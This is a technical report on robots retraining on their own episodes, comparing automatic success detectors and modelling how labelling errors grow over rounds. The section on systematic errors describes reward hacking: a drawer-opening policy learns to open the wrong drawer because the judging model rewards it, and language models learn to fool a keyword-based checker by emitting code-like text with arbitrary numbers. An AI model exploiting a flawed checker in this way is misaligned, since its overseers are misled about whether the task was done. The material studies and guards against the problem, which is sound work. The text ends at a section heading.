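Each figure comes from 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data. The flower result means little because it is the difference between two failures and one. The other gains are large. The final policies did an average of 16.7 percentage points better than six people who performed the same tasks by remote control.

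Human actions therefore contributed about 45 points of the improvement after the first training, and the robots' own episodes about 16. But that last stage removed 86 per cent of the remaining failures, cutting the failure rate from one in five to one in 37. For a robot that has to work all day, this may matter more than the earlier gain.

The same experiment compared RECAP as a rival method, with human corrections but only one round of retraining. It averaged about 86 per cent, only five points above the starting policies. On phone packaging it scored 75.0 per cent, slightly below its starting score, though with 120 trials the drop could be due to chance. These results may understate RECAP's performance, because a rival's version of a method may be less carefully tuned than the original. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) pursues the same aim with reinforcement learning and also treats deployment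 as a continuing source of training data.

### The chess experiment that found no gain

Kripner and Straka gave a cheap 3D-printed arm the task of picking up a chess king from one named square and putting it down on another. This is harder than it sounds because the policy has to find the squares from their names, and a grasp a few millimetres off centre knocks the king over.

Kripner and Straka ran their self-training experiments in a simulated copy of the setup, where they could test each policy 1,000 times. In the smaller experiment, they trained a policy on 1,000 demonstrations from a scripted expert, had it make 1,000 attempts, and trained a new policy on the demonstrations and attempts together. The larger experiment used 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 attempts. Each experiment had a single round of self-training. They compared the results with policies trained for equally long on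 the demonstrations alone.

The table shows the smaller experiment after 79,000 training updates.

| Training data and method | Success in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 29.9% |
| Plus the policy's successes (filtered behaviour cloning) | 32.9% |
| Plus all attempts, RECAP-style value function | 30.0% |
| Plus all attempts, every action marked by the episode's outcome | 29.8% |
| Attempts corrected by an automatic coach, RECAP-style | 34.7% |
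| Attempts corrected by an automatic coach, successes only | 28.9% |

At these success rates, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so most of the differences are noise. The automatic coach's policy had the best result, beating plain behaviour cloning on a harder set of moves, but it lost on an easier set, 46 per cent to 50. In the larger experiment, training on all attempts marked by outcome gave a 46 per cent success rate, against 48 for demonstrations alone. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning on a small network that adjusts the policy's movements, and none of four runs helped.

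When Kripner and Straka asked the outcome-marked policy for "bad" actions instead of "good" ones, its success rate fell from 30 to 24 per cent. The policy had learned a difference between the two kinds of action, but it was still no better than one trained only on demonstrations.

### What might separate this result from the successes?

Wrong success labels don't explain this result. The simulator graded every attempt from the king's actual final position, so these policies had more accurate labels than most real robots will have.

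The small amount of useful new data may explain part of it. A policy that succeeds 32 per cent of the time produces only about 320 successes in 1,000 attempts. In the same study, going from 1,000 to about 3,200 demonstrations raised success by eight points. If success rises evenly with each doubling of the data, 320 extra demonstrations would add about two points. Filtered behaviour cloning finished the smaller experiment about two points ahead, 34 per cent to 32. With a margin of error of three points, the experiment is too imprecise to show whether the policy's successes were worthless or as good as an expert's.

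The larger experiment has a different problem. Its figures of 46 and 48 per cent were measured after 79,000 training updates, less than half of the 165,000 needed for one pass through its 10,000 demonstrations. Kripner and Straka had found that a larger dataset made no difference until training had gone once through the smaller one, so even 10,000 new expert demonstrations would probably not have helped by that point. The researchers found no clear gain from any of their variants, but this result is weaker evidence against self-training than the number of episodes suggests.

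Another possible explanation is that a policy learns little new from copying its own successes. Kripner and Straka noticed that their policies' movements varied less than those of the scripted expert or a human operator. Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested this kind of copying on a real two-armed robot. Over five rounds of 20 attempts per task, retraining on successes alone raised the success rate from 40 to 55 per cent for stacking cups and from 25 to 30 per cent for putting a card into a wallet.

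Their own method did much better, reaching 90 and 80 per cent. It leaves the policy unchanged and trains a second model to predict how likely a movement is to lead to success. The policy generates many possible movements, and the robot performs an average of them, weighted towards those with higher predicted success. Because the second model predicts results rather than copying actions, it can also learn from failures. Part of the gain came from choosing movements in this way, which had already raised success to 65 and 40 per cent before the robot collected any new episodes.

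A failed attempt still doesn't show what the robot should have done. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failure*, used videos of people to help work that out. They trained one model on the videos to predict what an action will do to a scene and another to estimate how close the scene is to the goal, then adapted both to the robot. Given a moment from a failed attempt, the system finds a similar moment in a successful one, generates several alternative actions and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. The policy then trains on that action as a correction. Average success over seven real tasks reached 81 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for behaviour cloning on the same demonstrations, and no expert corrected the robot during the loop.

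Together these studies suggest that a loop works best when the policy has guidance beyond its own successes. In SOP that guidance came from a person, and in Chen and colleagues' work it came from models trained on human videos. But the chess policies did not benefit consistently from an automatic coach, and the 96-robot fleet improved a lot by copying only its own successes. The fleet started from better policies, gathered far more varied episodes, and used failures to decide what to copy. No one has varied these conditions one at a time, so we cannot say which of them mattered.

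It can also help to remove wasted actions from a successful episode before training on it, because a robot may succeed after several clumsy retries. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent plans the task and calls on a policy to handle the objects. The system removes the wasteful parts of its successful episodes, performs the tasks again without them, and then retrains. In simulation, this did not lower the success rate, and it cut the time per episode by 37.5 per cent and the cost of calls to the agent's language model by 41.3 per cent. A loop can therefore be worthwhile even for a robot that already succeeds nearly every time.

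Gains from training choices can also be mistaken for benefits of a loop. Kripner and Straka found that lowering the learning rate towards zero at the end of training raised one policy's success rate from 29 to 60 per cent without any new data. A team that did this only for the retrained policy could wrongly credit the loop with the resulting gain. Teams are also more likely to publish loops that work, so published results probably make loops look more dependable than they are.

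### What people still do

In all the main experiments with measured results, people chose the tasks. They did much of the remaining work as well.

| Study | Robots and rounds | Who or what judged success | Gain | Human help during the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grannen and colleagues | One robot, ten working days | Library catalogue | 32% to 72% of test images | 26 interventions |
| *SOP* | Up to ten robots, continuous updates | People or task-specific rewards | 57% to 80% at restocking, from the weaker starting policy | Corrections and resets |
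| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | 16 to 96 robots, continuous updates | People, for every episode | 81% to 97%, average of five tasks | Labels and resets |
| Giridhar and colleagues | One two-armed robot, five rounds | A person, for every episode | 40% to 90% and 25% to 80% | Labels |
| Kripner and Straka | Simulated arm, one round at each of two sizes | Simulator | None beyond noise | None |

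Resets are easy to overlook because researchers often leave them out of their measurements. The SOP team's throughput figures, for example, exclude the time people spent setting up the next attempt. In the 96-robot fleet, one attempt at packaging a phone took two to three minutes, so robots working without pause would have finished 32 to 48 attempts a minute. After each attempt, somebody would have had to unpack the box and record whether the attempt had succeeded. The real rate must have been lower, since robots wait for their resets. The method still spares people the skilled work of steering robots, but the unskilled work of resetting and recording remains and grows with the fleet.

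Equipment also fails. During the 96-robot run, a fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, or about once per robot every 35 hours. In one case, a robot lost its connection to a motion sensor and was out of action for about 13 minutes. Faults took up only 1.3 per cent of total robot time, because the software restarted each robot separately while the others carried on. Operators still had to repair the hardware. Researchers rarely publish what broken parts and repairs cost, so it is hard to say how much they add to the expense of unattended practice.

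### Which companies have shown that it works?

Physical Intelligence and the Chinese robot maker AgiBot have published the most relevant evidence. Physical Intelligence has described RECAP in enough detail for other groups to build their own versions, and AgiBot hosts the SOP research, including success rates and trial counts. Google DeepMind has also published work on fleet practice, including the steps-to-go method.

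These papers are stronger evidence that retraining on robot experience can work than that it already improves robots at customers' sites. Several use the term "deployment", but the conditions can be far from ordinary work. For instance, the SOP tests of folding and box assembly left out fetching the garment and preparing the cardboard. In the 96-robot study, "deployment" meant tabletop tasks with operators on hand to reset them.

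Other companies' claims are harder to check. Generalist AI reports holding 270,000 hours of data, but that figure doesn't show whether episodes from working robots improved its policies. To show that, a company would have to publish success rates before and after retraining, the number of trials, and the source of the episodes. Among robots doing useful work, Scanford comes closest to providing this evidence, but it is a university project and retrained only the model that reads the books.

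## How often does the system misjudge whether a robot succeeded?

In most of the successful loops described so far, people judged the attempts. A robot that practises overnight without staff needs an automatic judge, and automatic judges make many mistakes. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) compared 13 success detectors, and the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.50. On assembly work, where success can depend on whether two parts have actually joined, none scored above 0.60.

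### Where the labels come from

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour. The judgement can come from a person, a written rule, a trained model or a signal inside the policy. The survey finds that the fewer resources a judgement takes and the more often it is made, the less it tends to reveal about whether the robot did the task.

A person can judge almost any task and usually knows what the instruction meant. But people can be inconsistent, and a recording doesn't always show what happened. In *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), one person labelled 200 clips from public robot datasets and could not tell the outcome in 65 of them. Nobody labelled the clips a second time, so the study doesn't show how often two people would disagree about the rest.

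Sensor rules are easy to run and give the same answer for the same readings, but they check only what the sensor measures. Suppose the drawer robot infers that a drawer has opened 20 centimetres because its gripper has moved back that far. If the gripper slips off the handle or drags the whole cabinet along, the rule will still record a success. A rule can use the exact position of every object in simulation, but in a kitchen the software has to estimate those positions from imperfect measurements.

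Trained classifiers such as RoboCat's, which were wrong about one time in ten, need newly labelled recordings for each task. General vision-language models don't, because they can judge whether a robot succeeded at a new task from the written instruction and a video. Signals inside the policy, such as how uncertain it is about its next movement, take even less work to use. But they don't measure the physical result, such as a drawer's final position, and a policy can be confident when it is wrong.

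### FailBench and its 13 detectors

FailBench contains 2,197 recorded attempts, 1,176 of them failures, from 12 real-world and two simulated sources. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally. Most of the others are staged mistakes or altered recordings of successes. Natural failures make a better test because a detector can learn to recognise the traces left by a particular method of faking failure.

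Each detector judged from the instruction and the recording whether the robot had succeeded. The labels came from the people who collected the data. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of the recordings by hand and replaced any whose label looked wrong or ambiguous. They also left out attempts that some sources had graded as partly successful. The scores therefore mostly measure how well the detectors judge clear outcomes, but a working robot will produce many unclear ones.

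| Detector | Kind of model | Mean balanced accuracy | On contact-heavy assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | General | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Guardian | Failure detector | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | Failure detector | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | For robot work | 0.61 | 0.49 |
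| ViFailback-8B | Failure detector | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | For robot work | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | General | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detector | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Failure detector | 0.50 | 0.49 |

A balanced accuracy of 0.77 means roughly one wrong answer in four when successes and failures are equally common. That figure is an average, and scores vary widely by source. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.90 on one source of staged mistakes and 0.60 on two sources of natural ones, so a good score on one source is weak evidence of a good score on another.

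The five models built specifically to detect robot failures all did worse than every general model except the smallest. None of them beat the general model it was built from. Two scored about the same as their starting models, and the other three scored four to nine points lower. Guardian matched its starting model only because of two sources that Guardian's own developers had created. Without those sources, Guardian scored 0.60 and its starting model scored 0.64.

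RoboFAC's developers reported 80.6 per cent accuracy, but about 80 per cent of the attempts in the test set were failures, so a model that labelled every attempt a failure would have scored about as well. In FailBench's sample from the same dataset, RoboFAC labelled all 30 failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. A retraining loop that kept only the episodes RoboFAC labelled as successes would discard nearly all of the robot's successful episodes.

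### Contact, and the lean towards "success"

Navasardyan and colleagues think the detectors do well when the outcome can be judged by which object moved, and badly when it depends on physical contact. A peg that stops just short of its hole looks much like one that has gone in, and the difference may be a few dozen pixels. This explanation is plausible, but they based it on reading examples and did not sort all the failures by type.

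The best measurement supporting this claim is the assembly result, which comes from 124 clips of a robot arm working on a standard assembly board. With so few clips, the margin of error on a score is about nine points either way, so even the best detector, at 0.60, only just beat guessing. Later runs on the same clips, some with cropped or masked images, reached 0.61 to 0.65, so 0.60 is not a firm ceiling, though 0.65 would still be a poor score. Four of FailBench's sources also recorded force or sound, which might reveal contact that a camera misses, but none of the detectors used those recordings.

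The detectors tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear. Navasardyan and colleagues noticed this mainly by reading Gemma-4-31B's written reasoning. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, which stays empty, yet Gemma's reasoning describes the apple as clearly visible inside. In another, some grapes appear to be in the gripper from one camera, but two other cameras show them on the table, and Gemma again answered "success".

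They read only a small share of the errors, without a fixed procedure, and say that these observations have no statistical support. Some of the scores also suggest a bias towards "success". On 30 scripted kitchen failures, Gemini 3 Flash caught 12 in the main test and 17 in a later run, and RoboReward-8B caught none. But RoboFAC is heavily biased towards "failure", so an engineer has to measure each detector's bias separately.

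Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its answer was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. This suggests that brief reasoning did not cause the errors. More reasoning might still help, since harder cases may prompt longer reasoning.

Cropping the video helped slightly. One model looked at four frames and the instruction, without knowing the outcome, and drew a box around the area that would show whether the robot had succeeded. The detector then judged only that area. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. The crop corrected 223 wrong answers but made 160 right ones wrong, and on assembly the score rose only from 0.57 to 0.59. A majority vote of the three best detectors produced a similarly small gain at roughly three times the cost.

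### RoboRewardBench and its grades from 1 to 5

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested 22 models on a benchmark called RoboRewardBench, which has 2,831 episodes. Each model had to grade an episode from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The score is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's grade and the correct one:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat{r}_i - r_i|$$

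RoboReward 8B, built by the team that ran the comparison, had the lowest error, at 0.67. GPT-5 mini had an error of 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained on robot data, had 0.91. The worst model had 1.61.

These errors can't be converted into rates of false positives and false negatives. An error of 0.67 could mean that two grades in three were off by one point, or that one in six was off by four. For a loop that trains only on episodes graded 5, the second case could be far worse, because a total failure might get a 5.

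Lee and colleagues report three mistakes in which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 described the objects well but misjudged the event that determined success. In a false positive, the robot missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave a 5. When the researchers asked it to describe the video, it described the fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling the box along. In a false negative, the robot opened the drawer but got a 2, and the model's description ended with the gripper still in front of the handle. The third episode ended with a toy monkey hanging above a towel, and the model gave a 5 for placing it on the towel.

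The ranking deserves some caution. GPT-5 mini, which came second, had helped generate and check the benchmark's labels before people verified them. The researchers also created many of the failures artificially, by cutting a recording of a success short or pairing it with an instruction the robot had not followed. RoboReward learned from failures made in the same way.

That similarity may explain why RoboReward did so much worse on FailBench, which includes 100 clips from RoboRewardBench turned into yes-or-no questions. On those clips, RoboReward 8B scored 0.71, no better than the model it was trained from, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.86. Even so, Lee and colleagues used RoboReward's grades to train real robots with some success.

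### Are newer detectors better?

RoboJev, an open model released in October 2026 by the independent researcher Chen, looks much better at first. It estimates the probability that an attempt succeeded from ten frames of the attempt, plus the last frame from any extra cameras. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2 per cent on 268 test runs of the SO-101, a cheap robot arm. The table compares it with its starting model and with three leading general models from 2026, which received only four frames per attempt.

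| Test recordings | RoboJev | Starting model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 268 SO-101 runs | 95.2% | 88.1% | 93.3% | 92.8% | 91.9% |
| 80 of those runs, on two tasks absent from RoboJev's robot training | 92.5% | 91.3% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 92.5% |
| 459 attempts from unfamiliar laboratories and set-ups | 78.2% | 79.4% | 77.8% | 79.1% | 73.9% |

The 95.2 per cent figure applies to a type of robot and a test site that RoboJev had already seen in training. On attempts from unfamiliar laboratories, RoboJev was wrong about as often as its starting model, and the leading general models did no better. These scores are close to FailBench's best result, although FailBench uses different recordings.

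Models seem to be improving on easier material. The SO-101 runs come from a collection that FailBench also sampled. On FailBench's sample, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71 and Gemma 0.78. The 2026 models scored above 0.9 on Chen's selection, which covers other policies and may have been easier.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol supplied many of RoboJev's training labels, and keeping only the clips on which they agreed would not remove errors that both make. Chen also looked at the test sets while developing RoboJev, so the results do not come from a blind test.

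RoboJev's probabilities are also less reliable in new places. In unfamiliar laboratories, it often underestimated the chance of success, which would lead a retraining loop to discard good episodes. A team could correct for this by labelling some of its own recordings and adjusting the threshold. RoboJev could judge the rest quickly and cheaply. It takes about a quarter of a second per episode, and Chen puts the computing cost at 19 cents per thousand episodes, not counting video processing.

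The best evidence for automatic judges comes from *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which ran 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of policies controlling real robots and tested how well the final scores rank attempts. Three models picked the most complete attempt at a task at least three quarters of the time, while a random choice would be right less than half the time. With the strongest models, the highest-scoring tenth of attempts contained about twice the usual share of full successes. A system that retrains only on its top-scoring episodes can therefore get cleaner data than one that retrains on every episode judged a success.

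Liang and colleagues also found that general models detected dropped objects much more readily than misplaced ones. This is probably because a wrong placement looks like progress. All the models had to give a verdict even if the camera had missed the decisive moment, whereas the person who labelled Chen's clips could answer "unclear". More than a third of the single camera views showed too little to judge the task fully.

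### Why a weak policy gets worse labels

The quality of the accepted data depends on the policy as well as the detector. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that succeed, $s$ the share of successes that the detector accepts, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The share of accepted episodes that are real successes is then

$$\frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

A hypothetical detector that accepts 90 per cent of successes and 36 per cent of failures has a balanced accuracy of (0.90 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.77, the same as the best result in FailBench. The table shows what it would accept from 1,000 attempts.

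| Policy's success rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Share of accepted episodes that are real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 342 | 12% |
| 20% | 180 | 288 | 38% |
| 50% | 450 | 180 | 71% |
| 80% | 720 | 72 | 91% |

At a success rate of 80 per cent, the accepted data is fairly clean. At 20 per cent, most of the episodes labelled as successes are failures, even though the detector is no worse. The filter always multiplies the odds that an episode is a success by $s/f$, which here is 2.5. At a success rate of 20 per cent, it raises those odds only from 1:4 to 2.5:4.

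Whether a detector errs towards "success" or "failure" matters as much as its balanced accuracy. A stricter detector that accepts 64 per cent of successes and 10 per cent of failures also has a balanced accuracy of 0.77. It discards 72 of the 200 successes, and a weak policy produces few successes to begin with. But at a 20 per cent success rate, 62 per cent of the episodes it accepts are real successes, compared with 38 per cent for the lenient detector. The bias towards "success" in FailBench is therefore more damaging than a bias towards "failure" when a robot is still bad at a task.

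This calculation assumes that failures are equally hard to spot at every stage, which may be too pessimistic. An unskilled policy's failures can be obvious, as when the arm never reaches the object, while a skilled policy's are more often near misses. This is supported by one FailBench source, in which a robot moves items between bins and about 94 per cent of the available attempts failed. Nearly all the failures in the sample were attempts that ran out of time, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.89 on the sampled failures and successes combined. Even so, if it judged successes and failures equally well, only about a third of the attempts it accepted from the full pool would be real successes.

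Contact-heavy tasks have low success rates, and detectors judge them poorly. Suppose a robot succeeds at 20 per cent of its attempts to insert a peg, and the detector accepts 80 per cent of the successes and 60 per cent of the failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.60. Only 25 per cent of the accepted episodes would be real successes, slightly more than the 20 per cent in the unfiltered data. Automatic labels are therefore likely to be worst for the tasks a robot most needs to practise. A team can let a detector label a task its robot has nearly mastered, but for a new and delicate task it will probably need people to check the accepted episodes, or a sensor that measures contact directly.

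## When do labelling errors grow from one round of training to the next?

A detector's mistakes grow over the rounds when it accepts one kind of failure at a higher rate than it accepts the robot's attempts overall. The next policy then produces more of that failure, the detector accepts it again, and its share rises further. Mistakes spread randomly across failures dilute the training data and slow the robot's progress, but they do less harm because they don't teach it any particular wrong behaviour.

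The best measurement of this growth on a robot comes from *CriticHack* (October 2026), in which Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a robot arm to open a drawer, with an automatic judge scoring its attempts. As training went on, the arm became better at opening the right drawer but also more likely to open the wrong one.

### Random and systematic errors

The distinction between random and systematic errors comes from research on language models, where a program often marks each answer right or wrong and training rewards the answers marked right. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a marking error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the question or answer, such as a keyword. For example, a detector makes random errors if it accepts one failure in ten, whatever went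 wrong, and systematic errors if it accepts nearly every episode in which any drawer opens.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do in reinforcement learning. As before, $s$ and $f$ are the shares of successes and failures that the checker accepts. Let $J = s - f$. If $q$ is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, then in their simplified model it changes during training as

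$$\dot{q} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma(q)} \, q^2 (1-q)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(q)$ the spread of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If $J$ is above zero, wrong answers die out, and noise affects only how long that takes. If $J$ is below zero, they take over. Balanced accuracy equals $(1+J)/2$, so the boundary is the familiar 0.50. By this theory, even a detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.60 would eventually train a good policy, provided its errors were random.

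Labelling errors do more harm in real training runs, which end, than in runs that continue indefinitely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors in language-model training. In one study, a model scored 76 per cent on a mathematics test when trained with clean rewards, and 72 per cent when researchers flipped the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions. Another model collapsed when they flipped only 30 per cent. The survey concludes that the structure of errors matters more than their rate.

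Systematic false positives can do much more damage. Egashira and colleagues taught small models arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models improved but did not reach the accuracy that clean training achieved. When it was "python", they learned to write something resembling computer code and attach an arbitrary number, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's initial false-positive rate did not predict whether the models would improve or collapse, and they could collapse even when that rate was very low.

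Systematic false negatives, where the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, only delayed training. The models learned to avoid that format and answer correctly in other ways. A robot whose detector misses successes seen from one side could likewise learn to succeed in ways the detector recognizes, though its movements might become less varied. False positives are worse because they train the policy to copy failures.

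### What a filter does to each outcome

The same distinction applies to filtered behaviour cloning, and the algebra is short. Suppose each attempt ends in one of several outcomes. Outcome $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the attempts, and the detector accepts it at a rate $a_i$. If the next policy reproduces the accepted episodes exactly, the new share is

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i \, a_i}{\bar{a}}, \qquad \bar{a} = \sum_j p_j \, a_j$$

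where $\bar{a}$ is the share of all attempts that the detector accepts. An outcome therefore becomes more common whenever its acceptance rate is above the average, even if it is a failure. Dividing the equation for outcome $i$ by the one for outcome $j$ removes $\bar{a}$:

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \frac{a_i}{a_j} \cdot \frac{p_i}{p_j}$$

Each round multiplies the ratio of the two outcomes by $a_i/a_j$, so $k$ rounds multiply it by $(a_i/a_j)^k$ if the acceptance rates stay fixed.

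With random errors, all failures have the same acceptance rate $f$, so each round multiplies the odds of success by $s/f$. With the earlier hypothetical detector ($s = 0.90$, $f = 0.36$), a policy that starts at 20 per cent success would reach 38, 61 and then 80 per cent over three rounds. It improves even though failures make up most of the first accepted batch, because each round starts from a better policy than the last.

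### Three rounds with a drawer robot

The next example assumes that the detector accepts some kinds of failure more often than others. The starting shares come from the drawer robot in *CriticHack*: 17.2 per cent successes, 14.1 per cent attempts that opened the wrong drawer and 68.7 per cent other failures. Two of the acceptance rates come from a separate part of that study, in which an automatic success test accepted 73 per cent of successes and 89 per cent of wrong-drawer failures. The 10 per cent acceptance rate for other failures is an assumption.

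| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failures | Attempts accepted | Detector's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 17% | 14% | 69% | 32% | 0.75 |
| After round 1 | 39% | 39% | 21% | 66% | 0.56 |
| After round 2 | 44% | 53% | 3% | 79% | 0.44 |
| After round 3 | 40% | 60% | under 1% | 82% | 0.42 |

In the first round, the average acceptance rate is 32 per cent. Successes and wrong-drawer failures are both accepted more often than that, so both become more common and the other failures become rarer. By the third round, the average has risen to 79 per cent but the rate for successes is 73 per cent, so the success rate starts to fall. If the loop continued, the success rate would be back at about 17 per cent after nine rounds, and nearly all the other attempts would open the wrong drawer.

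A team that tracked only the share of attempts accepted would see improvement in every round. Even a team that measured true success would see two good rounds before the decline, and by then the robots would be opening the wrong drawer in more than half of their attempts.

The detector never changes in this example, but its balanced accuracy falls from 0.75, close to the best average in FailBench, to 0.42, which is worse than guessing. At the start, most failures are easy to recognise. Filtering removes those, leaving the failures the detector gets wrong. Gupta and Joshi report a similar case measured in language models, where a checker correctly rejected 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a stronger model's. A detector's accuracy on an old policy's recordings is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the next policy's.

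The table is idealised, and real loops would probably change more slowly. It assumes that each policy copies the accepted data exactly, that acceptance rates stay fixed and that training uses only the latest batch. Kripner and Straka's chess policy barely changed after a round with perfect labels, so exact copying is clearly too optimistic an assumption. A filter also can't increase an outcome that never occurs, and it takes many rounds to make a rare one common. If the robot opened the wrong drawer once for every 500 successes, that error would take more than 30 rounds at these rates to become as common as success. In a loop of only a few rounds, the faults that matter are therefore those the starting policy already shows fairly often.

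### How much do trusted demonstrations help?

Engineers can hold the drift back by mixing demonstrations into every round. If a share $m$ of the training data consists of demonstrations, and $d_i$ is the share of them that end in outcome $i$, the rule becomes

$$p_i' = (1-m)\,\frac{p_i \, a_i}{\bar{a}} + m \, d_i$$

The next table applies this to the same robot, assuming that every demonstration opens the right drawer.

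| Demonstrations in each round's data | Success after three rounds | Wrong drawer after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% |
| 10% | 56% | 44% |
| 25% | 74% | 25% |
| 50% | 92% | 8% |

With 10 per cent demonstrations, the wrong-drawer share settles at about 44 per cent. The fault grows relative to success by a factor of 89/73, so it dies out only if demonstrations dilute it by more than that, which means $(1-m) \times 89/73 < 1$. Demonstrations must therefore make up more than 18 per cent of the data.

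These figures overstate the benefit of the demonstrations, because a policy trained on successful episodes doesn't always succeed. The drawer robot had learned from demonstrations and opened the right drawer only 17 per cent of the time. If the demonstrations instead only pulled the policy back towards its starting behaviour, and made up half of the data, the wrong-drawer share after three rounds would be 33 per cent instead of 60, but the success rate would be 29 per cent instead of 40.

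*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this trade-off for models that retrain on selected samples of their own output. With reference data in every round, the expected reward still ends up above its starting level. If the selected samples make up a small enough part of the data, the model also stays within a fixed distance of the reference. The researchers tested this on an image generator, keeping the pictures that a classifier was most confident about. The filter was not set to favour any of the ten kinds of picture, but without real images the proportions of each kind became more unequal every round. When two thirds of the training data were real images, the proportions stayed roughly even. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous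 Human Curation* (2025) likewise classes retraining on selected output alone as unstable when the reward contains bounded errors, and retraining with regularisation, which limits the updates, as stable.

A fixed set of demonstrations gradually loses influence in a pool that only grows. If a team starts with 500 demonstrations and adds 1,000 accepted episodes a round, the demonstrations make up 33 per cent of the pool after one round and 14 per cent after three. To keep their share constant, engineers have to sample them more often during training or record new ones.

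### The CriticHack experiment

Luo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, so their experiment tests the direction of this drift but not its speed in the worked example. In a simulator, an arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer started partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm failed at its task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out.

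Robometer, a reward model, judged each attempt from the instruction and eight frames of the attempt, and its estimate of the probability of success served as the reward. Each training run took 5,040 practice episodes. The researchers then tested the policy from 512 fixed starting conditions and used the simulator's record of the drawers to measure the outcome.

A control run used the same starting policy, training method and budget, but rewarded the policy for how far the middle drawer had really opened. Other runs used RoboReward-8B as the judge, or followed a published training recipe for Robometer that rewards progress during the attempt and stops when the model detects success.

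| Reward during training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both outcomes increased in all five runs with Robometer. Wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 25 per cent of attempts. The control changed by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error, so the extra failures came from the judge, not the task or the training method.

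With a second starting policy, most of the new wrong-object failures came from attempts that had previously failed in some other way. Over five Robometer runs, 189 of these attempts became wrong-object failures and 302 became successes, while only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. As in the first round of the worked example, training mostly replaced hopeless attempts with either the right behaviour or a plausible wrong one.

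The researchers then ran the simulation-trained policies on a real Franka arm and a matching cabinet, without further training. Each row of this table covers 120 trials.

| Policy on the real arm | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true drawer opening | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one. The 14.2-point gap between the two trained groups has a wide margin of error (about 4 to 25 points), but it is in the same direction as in the simulator. A team that counted only successes would have seen a rise from 10.8 to 17.5 per cent and might well have approved the new policy.

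The set-up made this mistake easy. The upper drawer was already ajar, and the starting policy pulled it about once in every seven attempts. The effect might have been smaller if every drawer had been shut. The hardware trials also covered only this one task.

### How an overall score of 0.850 hid the fault

Before training, Robometer had seemed good at telling successes from failures. Luo and colleagues measured its AUROC at 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

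That figure averages over two very different comparisons. Of the 424 failures, 352 were attempts that achieved little, and Robometer separated them from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. The other 72 were wrong-object failures, and against those it managed only 0.539. Because the easy failures made up 83 per cent of the total, the overall score was

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.850$$

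Robometer could detect that a drawer had opened but was poor at identifying which one. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, it still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one.

### Predicting which failures will grow

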